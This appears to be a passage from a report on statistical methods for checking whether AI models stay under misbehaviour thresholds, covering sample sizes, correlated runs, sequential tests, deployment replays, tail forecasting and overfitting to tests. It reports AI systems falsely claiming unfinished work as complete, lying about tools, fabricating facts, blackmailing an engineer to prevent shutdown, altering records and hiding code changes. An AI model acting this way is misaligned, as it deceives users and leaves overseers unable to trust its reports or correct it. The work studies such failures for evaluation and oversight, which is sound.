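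*EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk of False Permit Violations* argues that the change makes sewage works more likely to fail wrongly. This is a fair criticism of any test that reverses the burden of proof without limiting false failures. EPA addressed it by limiting both false failures and false passes, whereas the traditional method had formally limited only one of them. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing a plan, such as 12 failures in 19,440 runs, so that a company knows its chance of a false failure before testing starts.

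The burden of proof would have changed the result for Grok 4.1 with reasoning, which scored 0.49 on MASK against xAI's limit of one half. It would have passed if the rule were to fail only models shown to be over the limit, but not if models had to be shown to be under it at 95% confidence, which would have required a score of 0.473 or less. Without reasoning, Grok 4.1 scored 0.46 and would have passed under either rule.

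### Repeated runs of one scenario

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. GS and colleagues start each trial from a freshly drawn state and reset the simulator, so nothing carries over. An agent's test environment also needs to be reset between runs, because files or notes left by one run could affect the next. Human testers can break the assumption too. If an expert tries 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last response, Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts the whole session as one trial.

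The most common problem is repetition. Good scenarios are hard to write, so a tester may write 300 and run each one ten times. But if an agent reports honestly on a scenario nine times, it will probably do so the tenth time as well, so the last run adds little information. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. At a correlation of 0, runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and at 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 811 independent runs.

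| Correlation | Approximate worth of 3,000 runs (300 scenarios × 10) | Chance that an agent at 1 in 1,000 has a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 811 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 411 | 55% |
| 1 | 300 | 74% |

The last column comes from a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate. Kaur recommends such a model because the effective number of runs is an approximation and should not be used in the formula for an exact bound. Entering the effective number, 811, in (1 − p)^n would give a false pass rate of 44%, compared with 27% under the beta-binomial model. Both are far above the intended 5%. Under the beta-binomial model, a tester would need 693 scenarios with ten clean runs each to bring the rate down to 5%.

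Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured such correlations in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* by running agents up to 64 times on each question. They found values of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that often need several tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. Both test capability, and rare misbehaviour could be more or less correlated. A regulator could assume a high correlation until a company measures its own.

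For a fixed number of runs, using as many scenarios as possible gives the most information. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when differences between scenarios account for most of the variation. Running 100 scenarios four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 scenarios 40 times each. Repeating scenarios makes sense only when they are expensive to write. If writing a scenario costs 50 times as much as running it once, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, about 11 runs per scenario gives the most information for the money.

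Apollo's 10,000 runs of Astra on one simulated research job are an extreme case. They give a precise rate for that job, with an upper bound of 0.25%, but are weak evidence of how often the model would falsify data in other jobs. Results from separate scenarios can also be correlated if the scenarios share a template. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 reduce a test's effective sample size to 29% of its number of prompts.

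Companies' reports often omit the information readers need to correct for this. According to Kaur, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts for its 2023 Claude 2 model card and reported that 4 prompts produced harmful responses. The 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them. The card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody outside the company could calculate that rate.

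### Limits on several failures

A rule may set separate limits on minor, costly and irreversible false completions, or on different behaviours. Requiring the model to pass every test before deployment does not make false passes more likely, because a model over any one limit passes the test for that limit at most 5% of the time. Similarly, the FDA says that requiring a drug trial to succeed on every primary endpoint does not inflate false positives.

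False fails become more likely when an agent must meet several limits. Suppose there are three limits, the agent's true failure rate is half of each one, and each test allows up to 12 failures in 19,440 runs. If the results are independent, the agent passes all three tests only 55% of the time. Allowing up to 20 failures in about 29,000 runs would raise its chance of passing all three to about 82%. Testers can use the same runs for all three limits if each task gives the agent an opportunity for each kind of failure.

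Only one of the three tests is likely to stop a model that is safe in two respects and dangerous in the third. If a company made each test more lenient because there are three, such a model would pass more often. The leniency would be reasonable if bad models always exceeded all three limits, because they would then have to be lucky three times to pass.

The opposite problem arises when one success out of several is enough. In drug trials, the FDA normally allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. With two independent endpoints, either of which could justify approval, that chance rises to about 5%, and with ten to about 22%. An AI company could create the same problem by testing an agent at ten reasoning settings and releasing whichever one passed. If all ten were exactly at the threshold, and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 40% of the time. Retesting after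 a failure has a similar effect.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of chances to pass. With ten settings, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which raises the number of clean runs required per setting from 2,995 to 5,296. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict, relaxing the standard with each test that succeeds.

Any correction depends on an accurate count of the tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report. The public record that fixes the endpoint should therefore also list every setting, grader and task group the company will test.

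### Stopping a test early

Running all 19,440 tasks is wasteful if the result is clear much sooner. If the plan allows 12 failures, testing can stop at the thirteenth, because no later result could change the outcome. An agent that fails an average of one task in 100 would reach that point after about 1,300 runs.

Stopping for success is harder because each extra check gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a tester recalculates the exact upper bound after each run and stops as soon as it falls below 1 in 1,000. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 could pass with no failures after 2,995 runs, with one after 4,742, with two after 6,294, and so on. Each of these chances alone carries a 5% risk of a false pass, but the combined risk reaches about 17% by 19,440 runs, and with an unlimited budget the agent would eventually pass.

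*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) offers a way to stop early without losing the guarantee. After each run, the tester calculates the probability that the full test will end in a pass, assuming the remaining runs come from a model at the threshold. If that probability is high enough, the tester can stop. For example, after 13,000 clean runs, even a model at the threshold would have about a 98% chance of finishing the 19,440 runs with no more than 12 failures.

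An older method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible rates. After each run, the tester calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at a rate of 1 in 2,000 than at 1 in 1,000. Each clean run raises this ratio slightly, and each failure roughly halves it. The model passes when the ratio reaches 20, which takes about 5,990 runs plus 1,390 for every failure.

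This works for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20. An agent whose misbehaviour rate is at or above the threshold therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, however long the test continues. An agent at a tenth of the threshold would pass after about 7,000 runs on average. An agent at half the threshold would need about 19,500, roughly as many as the fixed plan, but would almost always pass eventually. A regulator would still need to set a maximum number of runs, which would cause some agents below the threshold to fail but would not let any more agents at or above it pass.

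Some valid methods are too cautious for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that stops with a pass or a fail once its confidence range lies entirely on one side of the limit. The range remains valid no matter when the tester stops, but its width comes from Hoeffding's inequality. As a result, at a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, a model would need about 3.4 million runs without a failure to pass.

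A developer may also want to know whether testing has missed a kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues assume that developers can fix or plan for failures they have already seen, such as an agent deleting a database. The developer can check the bound after every run and stop testing when it is low enough.

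The Good–Turing method, the usual approach to this question, was originally used to estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. On records of real coding sessions, Li and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than versions of that method did. Their bound would complement a misbehaviour threshold but could not replace one. An agent that made the same false report in every task would soon produce no new kinds of failure, so a company would still have to test whether its fix for the false reports had worked.

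### What existing test suites can prove

Kaur applied the zero-failure calculation to eight widely used safety test suites. Zero failures on AdvBench, a suite of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174. Zero failures on the largest suite, which had 2,100 prompts, gives an upper bound of 0.14%, or about 1 in 701.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean runs, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. None is large enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000, because a model that fails at that rate would still have too high a chance of a clean result.

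| True rate | Clean result on 520 prompts | Clean result on 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% |

Showing that a new model is better than an old one usually takes more runs than showing that it is under a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. None of the eight suites has nearly that many. A company could use some of them to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but not to reliably detect that fall.

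Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor that could benefit if companies decide they need more testing. But anyone can check the calculations with (1 − p)^n, and Kaur argues against dismissing existing benchmarks as worthless. A more serious limitation is that the audit took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates. The suites also measure different things. The 2,100-prompt suite consists of multiple-choice questions, and another tests whether models refuse harmless requests, so even a perfect score on either would not bound the rate of harmful actions.

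Enlarging the suites would help with a limit of 1 in 1,000. For much rarer failures, Kaur recommends using other kinds of evidence, since a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100,000 test runs. Testers can try to forecast failures too rare to observe, but a forecast, like a direct count, depends on the scenarios they choose.

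## Choosing scenarios and predicting rates in real use

A test with enough runs to check a limit of 1 in 1,000 can still mislead if its scenarios differ from the tasks that users set. Even rewording a request can change the rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested, and estimated how likely several small open models were to give a harmful answer to each version. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the most effective rewording, which meant much the same.

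A misbehaviour rate therefore depends on both the model and the population of situations it faces. Testers cannot observe users' tasks before release, so they have to choose scenarios to represent them, and this choice can decide whether the model passes.

### Representative samples and stress tests

A representative sample contains tasks in the same proportions as real use, so its failure rate estimates the failure rate in real use. A stress test contains tasks that the tester expects to cause trouble. This is a good way to learn how a model fails, and often the only way to see a rare, serious failure before users do, but the failure rate mostly reflects how difficult the tester made the tasks.

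OpenAI runs a stress test built from real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns in a system card that the test's error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, reports results from this test alongside the rates in real ChatGPT conversations. The figures below are for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

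| Disallowed output | Difficult prompts | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63 |
| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 14 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39 |
| Extremism | 0 | 5 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0 | 11 |

No single conversion factor links the two columns. On the difficult prompts, violent output is two and a half times as common as sexual content, but in real use sexual content is eight times as common as violent output. The last two rows are more worrying for a regulator, because GPT-5.4 had a clean score on the difficult prompts and still produced both kinds of output for users. Safeguards around the model may explain part of the gap, because OpenAI leaves them out when it runs the difficult prompts.

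Automated searches for failures have the same limitation, but more severely. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a search moves towards prompts that cause failures, so it shows where a model fails but not how probable those prompts are. According to Jones and colleagues, a search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in use and miss others because it looked in the wrong place.

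A regulator needs both stress tests and representative samples, because they suit different rules. A stress test suits a rule that a model must never do something, or must do no worse than its predecessor on the same hard cases. A limit on how often a model misbehaves, such as 1 in 1,000 tasks, requires a sample that represents the tasks in real use, or one that the tester can correct to match them.

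### Reweighting a sample

The usual correction is stratified sampling. The tester divides tasks into groups, called strata, and tests each group separately. The tester then averages the groups' failure rates, weighting each by the group's share of tasks, just as Levy and Perl's method combines conditions.

Suppose a tester runs an agent on three kinds of task, with 20,000 tasks of each kind. The agent's customers are offices and software firms, which use it for different mixes of work.

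| Kind of task | False completions in 20,000 runs | Rate | Share in offices | Share in software firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions and edits | 4 | 0.02% | 80% | 50% |
| Repairs with a clear check | 20 | 0.1% | 17% | 40% |
| Long unattended jobs | 200 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

For offices, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.02% + 0.17 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 1%, or 0.063%. For software firms, it is 0.15%. With a limit of 0.1%, the agent passes for offices and fails for software firms, although both rates come from the same 60,000 runs. Chance does not explain the difference, because the office rate is still below the limit, at 0.095%, even if the tester replaces each group's rate with its own 95% upper bound, which exaggerates the uncertainty.

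Pooling the runs without weights would give 224 failures in 60,000, or 0.37%, which is not the right rate for either set of customers. The tester chose to run a third of the tests on long jobs, and the weights remove the effect of that choice.

Testing so many long jobs is worthwhile because they account for almost half of the failures in offices but only 3% of the work. A representative sample of 60,000 office tasks would contain about 1,800 long jobs and 18 of their failures, too few to measure their failure rate well. The most efficient split would give long jobs about 15% of the runs. With that split, about 37,000 runs would estimate the overall rate as precisely as the representative sample of 60,000, although long jobs take longer to run.

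The weights deserve as much scrutiny as the failure counts. A company should therefore set the groups and their weights before the test, using evidence from its usage records, and publish the rate for each group so that a customer with an unusual mix of work can calculate its own rate. Weights cannot correct for groups that the tester left out or for test tasks that are easier than the real ones.

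### Replaying past conversations

A company that already runs a popular model has a large sample of real requests. Williams and colleagues used it in a method called deployment simulation, which has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
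4. Fix the instructions for the graders, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The method needs no invented scenarios, and it tests the new model on requests in roughly the proportions in which users make them. It also gives the model fewer cues that distinguish a test from real use.

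Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 graded the conversations for 20 categories of failure. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine covered the model's honesty and conduct, including lying about tools, inventing facts and falsely claiming to have finished work.

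The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the study, when a failure became noticeably more or less common with a new model, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

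Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. All 13 cases involve disallowed content, the only category the difficult prompts test, and rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company cannot know before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, including smaller changes, the replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses among the 13 concerned extremism, where the models' scores were always zero and so could not show a change. The replay is probably better at this task, but by less than the percentages suggest.

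Setting a threshold requires forecasting the rate itself, which is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses, were as follows.

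| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

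The replay was most accurate for lying about tools (first row). The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. The worst error was for calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

An alternative that takes almost no work is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would beat this assumption, but it did not. Its forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was hard to improve on. The replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5,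 and in only 3 of the other nine.

The replay also predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories. The overall difference was just significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates. Both mistakes had made the replay look better than it was, and the researchers, to their credit, disclosed them.

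The row on unfinished work is the closest measure of false completion in ordinary chat. GPT-5.4's rate was 259.1 per 100,000, or about 1 in 386, so the model would have failed a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the forecast would have predicted this. But the figure is per response, and it includes answers that did not address the user's question.

### Sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service, or because users ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The requests came from that model's actual users, so any error had to come from the replay. They also compared forecasts based on GPT-5.2's conversations with forecasts based on GPT-5.4's, which isolated the effect of the change in requests.

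The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the replayed responses differently from the live service. They have since fixed it, but how much the fix helped won't be clear until the next model is tested.

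The requests also shift over time. In a typical category, a model's failure rate varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. A threshold rule should state the period over which it averages the rate, because a model could pass in one week and fail in another. The researchers concluded that using only the most recent conversations would probably have reduced their errors.

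Tools are a harder problem. An agent may search the web, edit files or send messages, and the files and websites will have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, working from about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave it four aids:

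- the original session, so that it could repeat the same results and the same faults
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

They then showed another model pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Simulated sessions that look real to one model could still give the wrong forecast rates. But when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

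The replay covers a single response, and simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. The counts depend on the grader, which read the model's private reasoning when it looked for dishonesty. If future models reason less openly, the grader will miss more dishonesty.

### Conversations left out

The main forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out:

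- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models
- temporary chats
- OpenAI's employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build the models into their own products
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments

Privacy and practicality were good reasons for these exclusions, but they remove much of the work in which a false completion does the most harm. For example, the sample leaves out agents that banks build on the API and Codex tasks that developers leave running overnight. People who choose temporary chats may also ask for different things from people who don't.

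Weighting a stratified sample cannot correct for services with no runs, so a pass based on that sample should apply only to the services it covers. For the others, a company could ask some business customers to contribute past tasks, or test with written scenarios and report those results separately.

### A version for outsiders

Outside testers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so a regulator who used the replay would have to rely on the company. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication.

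They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five OpenAI models and compared the results with private data. The forecasts were useful but rough, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues' version of the experiment covered three of the models, and its average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

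Companies usually hide a model's private reasoning from outsiders. Grading without it raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but roughly tripled their errors on concealed uncertainty.

The approach worked badly for agent failures. Its errors in six such categories, including false claims of finished work, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. An outside tester could therefore use public chats to check a company's figures on hate or sexual content, but not its figures on agents' false claims of finished work. Checking those would take a newer public collection of agent tasks, which companies could compare with their private data.

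Another advantage of public conversations is that testers can give the same ones to every company's models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as inventing facts. If the second explanation is right, regulators can learn little from either ranking about the rare failures that worry them most.

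### How much error a threshold can bear

Whether a forecast error changes the verdict depends on how close the model's real rate is to the limit. If each of the 20 categories had a limit of 100 per 100,000, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have led to the right verdict in 19. The exception would have been sexual content, where the forecast was 92.1 per 100,000 and the real rate was 110.2, so an error of only 1.2 times would have caused a false pass. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, but this would not have changed the verdict because the real rate was well under the limit.

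Assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have given the right verdict in 18 of the 20 categories, but it would have missed the rise in lying about tools, which is the kind of change a threshold is meant to catch. With a stricter limit of 1 in 10,000, this assumption and the replay would each have been right in 17 categories. The replay would have wrongly passed calculator hacking, whose actual rate was three and a half times that limit.

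More replays would not fix this kind of error. In 200,000 responses, a failure with a rate of 1 in 1,000 appears about 200 times, and chance rarely moves that count by more than about 14%. The upper bound from the previous section accounts only for chance, so a tester who applied it to a forecast without raising it would be far too confident.

The simplest way to allow for forecast error is to add a safety margin, which the EU Code already requires without specifying its size. For GPT-5.4, the real rate was more than double the forecast in 5 of the 20 categories, more than triple in 3, and more than quadruple only for calculator hacking. A fourfold margin would have covered the other 19. With that margin, a company could release a model under a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if its forecast was below 1 in 4,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 12,000 replays with no misbehaviour.

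This margin is based on one model's results, and the improved replay may need a smaller one. With this margin, a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would usually fail, even though that rate is well within the limit. A regulator could allow a smaller margin for companies that publish their forecasts before each release and the real rates afterwards. A company whose forecasts had stayed within a factor of two of the real rates for several models would have a good case for a margin of two.

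Measurement error can matter less when comparing two models than when checking one against an absolute limit. If a company replays the same conversations with the old model and the new one, a flaw in the replay often affects both and partly cancels out. This may be why the forecasts were more accurate about the direction of change than about the rate. OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol this way on the same coding tasks, so its finding that Astra had about half as many serious flags is more trustworthy than either model's rate.

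### Failures too rare to observe

A replay is of little use for very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its version to measure anything less common than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, yet it would happen about a hundred times in a service with a billion conversations.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from prompts that have not yet caused one. Their method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the bad behaviour. One safe answer doesn't show whether the chance of a harmful one is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, so they measure the probability itself. If the riskiest prompts in a small test are far riskier than the rest, a larger set will probably contain some that are riskier still.

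With a test of 1,000 prompts, the method works like this:

1. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, either by running it many times or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The highest marks the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts, and the tenth highest marks the riskiest 1 in 100.
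4. Plot each of the ten scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts at or above it, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a much smaller fraction, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, under which the points in step 4 lie close to a line.

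Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, −ln p falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | −ln p of the riskiest | Its chance of failure | Basis |
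|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the tester ran each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly see no failures. Yet among a million prompts from the same source, the worst one is forecast to produce a failure about once in 15 attempts.

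That figure describes the worst prompt, whereas a misbehaviour rate is the average over all prompts. In this example the average is about one in a million, and most of it comes from prompts riskier than any in the test. A tester who averaged the 1,000 measured probabilities would therefore greatly underestimate the rate. When setting thresholds, avoiding this underestimate is the best reason to forecast the tail.

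### How far to trust the extrapolation

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used small subsets to forecast the result for the worst prompt in much larger subsets. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

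However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, with an average error of about a factor of 20.

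All the models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are more than two years old. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, because that is quick to calculate, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many different wordings. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling counted any answer that contained a key term, and its forecasts were also fairly accurate. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to test for behaviour such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, but the answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

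Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper way to measure the chance of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves much more often, collect its answers, and give each harmful one a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the normal model / probability of the answer from the altered model

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the normal model to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these values over all the altered model's answers, with safe answers counted as zero, estimates the normal model's failure rate. This is the same correction as in stratified sampling, applied to answers instead of tasks. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the normal model, and could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But testers need the model's weights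 (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which companies with the most capable models rarely share with outsiders. The experiments used small models that answered single questions without a separate reasoning step.

Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, only requires sending prompts and reading responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction with the worst responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 responses to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers. However, the prompts are strings of words generated from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model changed the results considerably. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities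 can be used to compare models but not to estimate rates in real use.

Extrapolation also assumes that test prompts and prompts in real use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. It is most plausible for a stable service whose future requests resemble past ones, and least plausible when a better model leads users to hand over harder work or when people looking for weaknesses change their prompts after each attempt. A company that lets its agent make bank payments for the first time has no past conversations in which a payment could have gone wrong.

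With errors this large, a forecast of a rare failure is better grounds for stopping a release than for approving one. If the forecast is well above the limit, the company can test the riskiest prompts directly to check whether the danger is real. A forecast well below the limit is much weaker evidence, because about a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low even when the test prompts and later prompts came from the same source.

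## Overfitting to published tests and repeated attempts

Counting failures and forecasting them both assume that the company has not fitted its model to the test. A company can lower a measured misbehaviour rate without lowering the rate that users experience, much as car makers could legally tune a vehicle for a driving cycle they knew in advance. It can do this without dishonesty by training the model on the test scenarios or close copies, adjusting the model until it passes, submitting the best of many versions, or retaking the test after failing.

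### Training on the test

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages, some of which contain published tests. Developers also deliberately write training examples that resemble a test, to fix faults the test revealed.

Such a fix may not improve behaviour much beyond the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to Anthropic's published tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. The model's average misbehaviour rate on three of the tests fell from 22% to 15% with examples in which it simply resisted the temptation, to about 3% with examples that also gave ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of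 those. But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Under a 2% limit on the original tests, the model would have gone from a clear fail to a pass with no improvement in the audit.

The same researchers also got the measured rate down to about 1% by training on a far smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations look quite unlike the tests, and the resulting model did best in the wider audit. A drop in the measured rate can therefore reflect a real improvement or a narrow one, and the original test can't show which.

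Anthropic released two models with the narrow kind of training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on invented scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog later searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

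Capability scores can rise in the same way. Chatbot Arena is a website that publicly ranks models using people's votes between answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

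### Tuning until the score passes

A developer who never trains on a test suite can still overfit to it by using its score to make decisions. Suppose an agent makes false reports on 2% of tasks and fails 6 of a suite's 300 scenarios. In what looks like ordinary debugging, the team rewrites the agent's instructions, reruns the suite, keeps the change if fewer scenarios fail, and repeats this until none do. If each change helps only with the scenario that prompted it, the agent will still make false reports on close to 2% of tasks in use.

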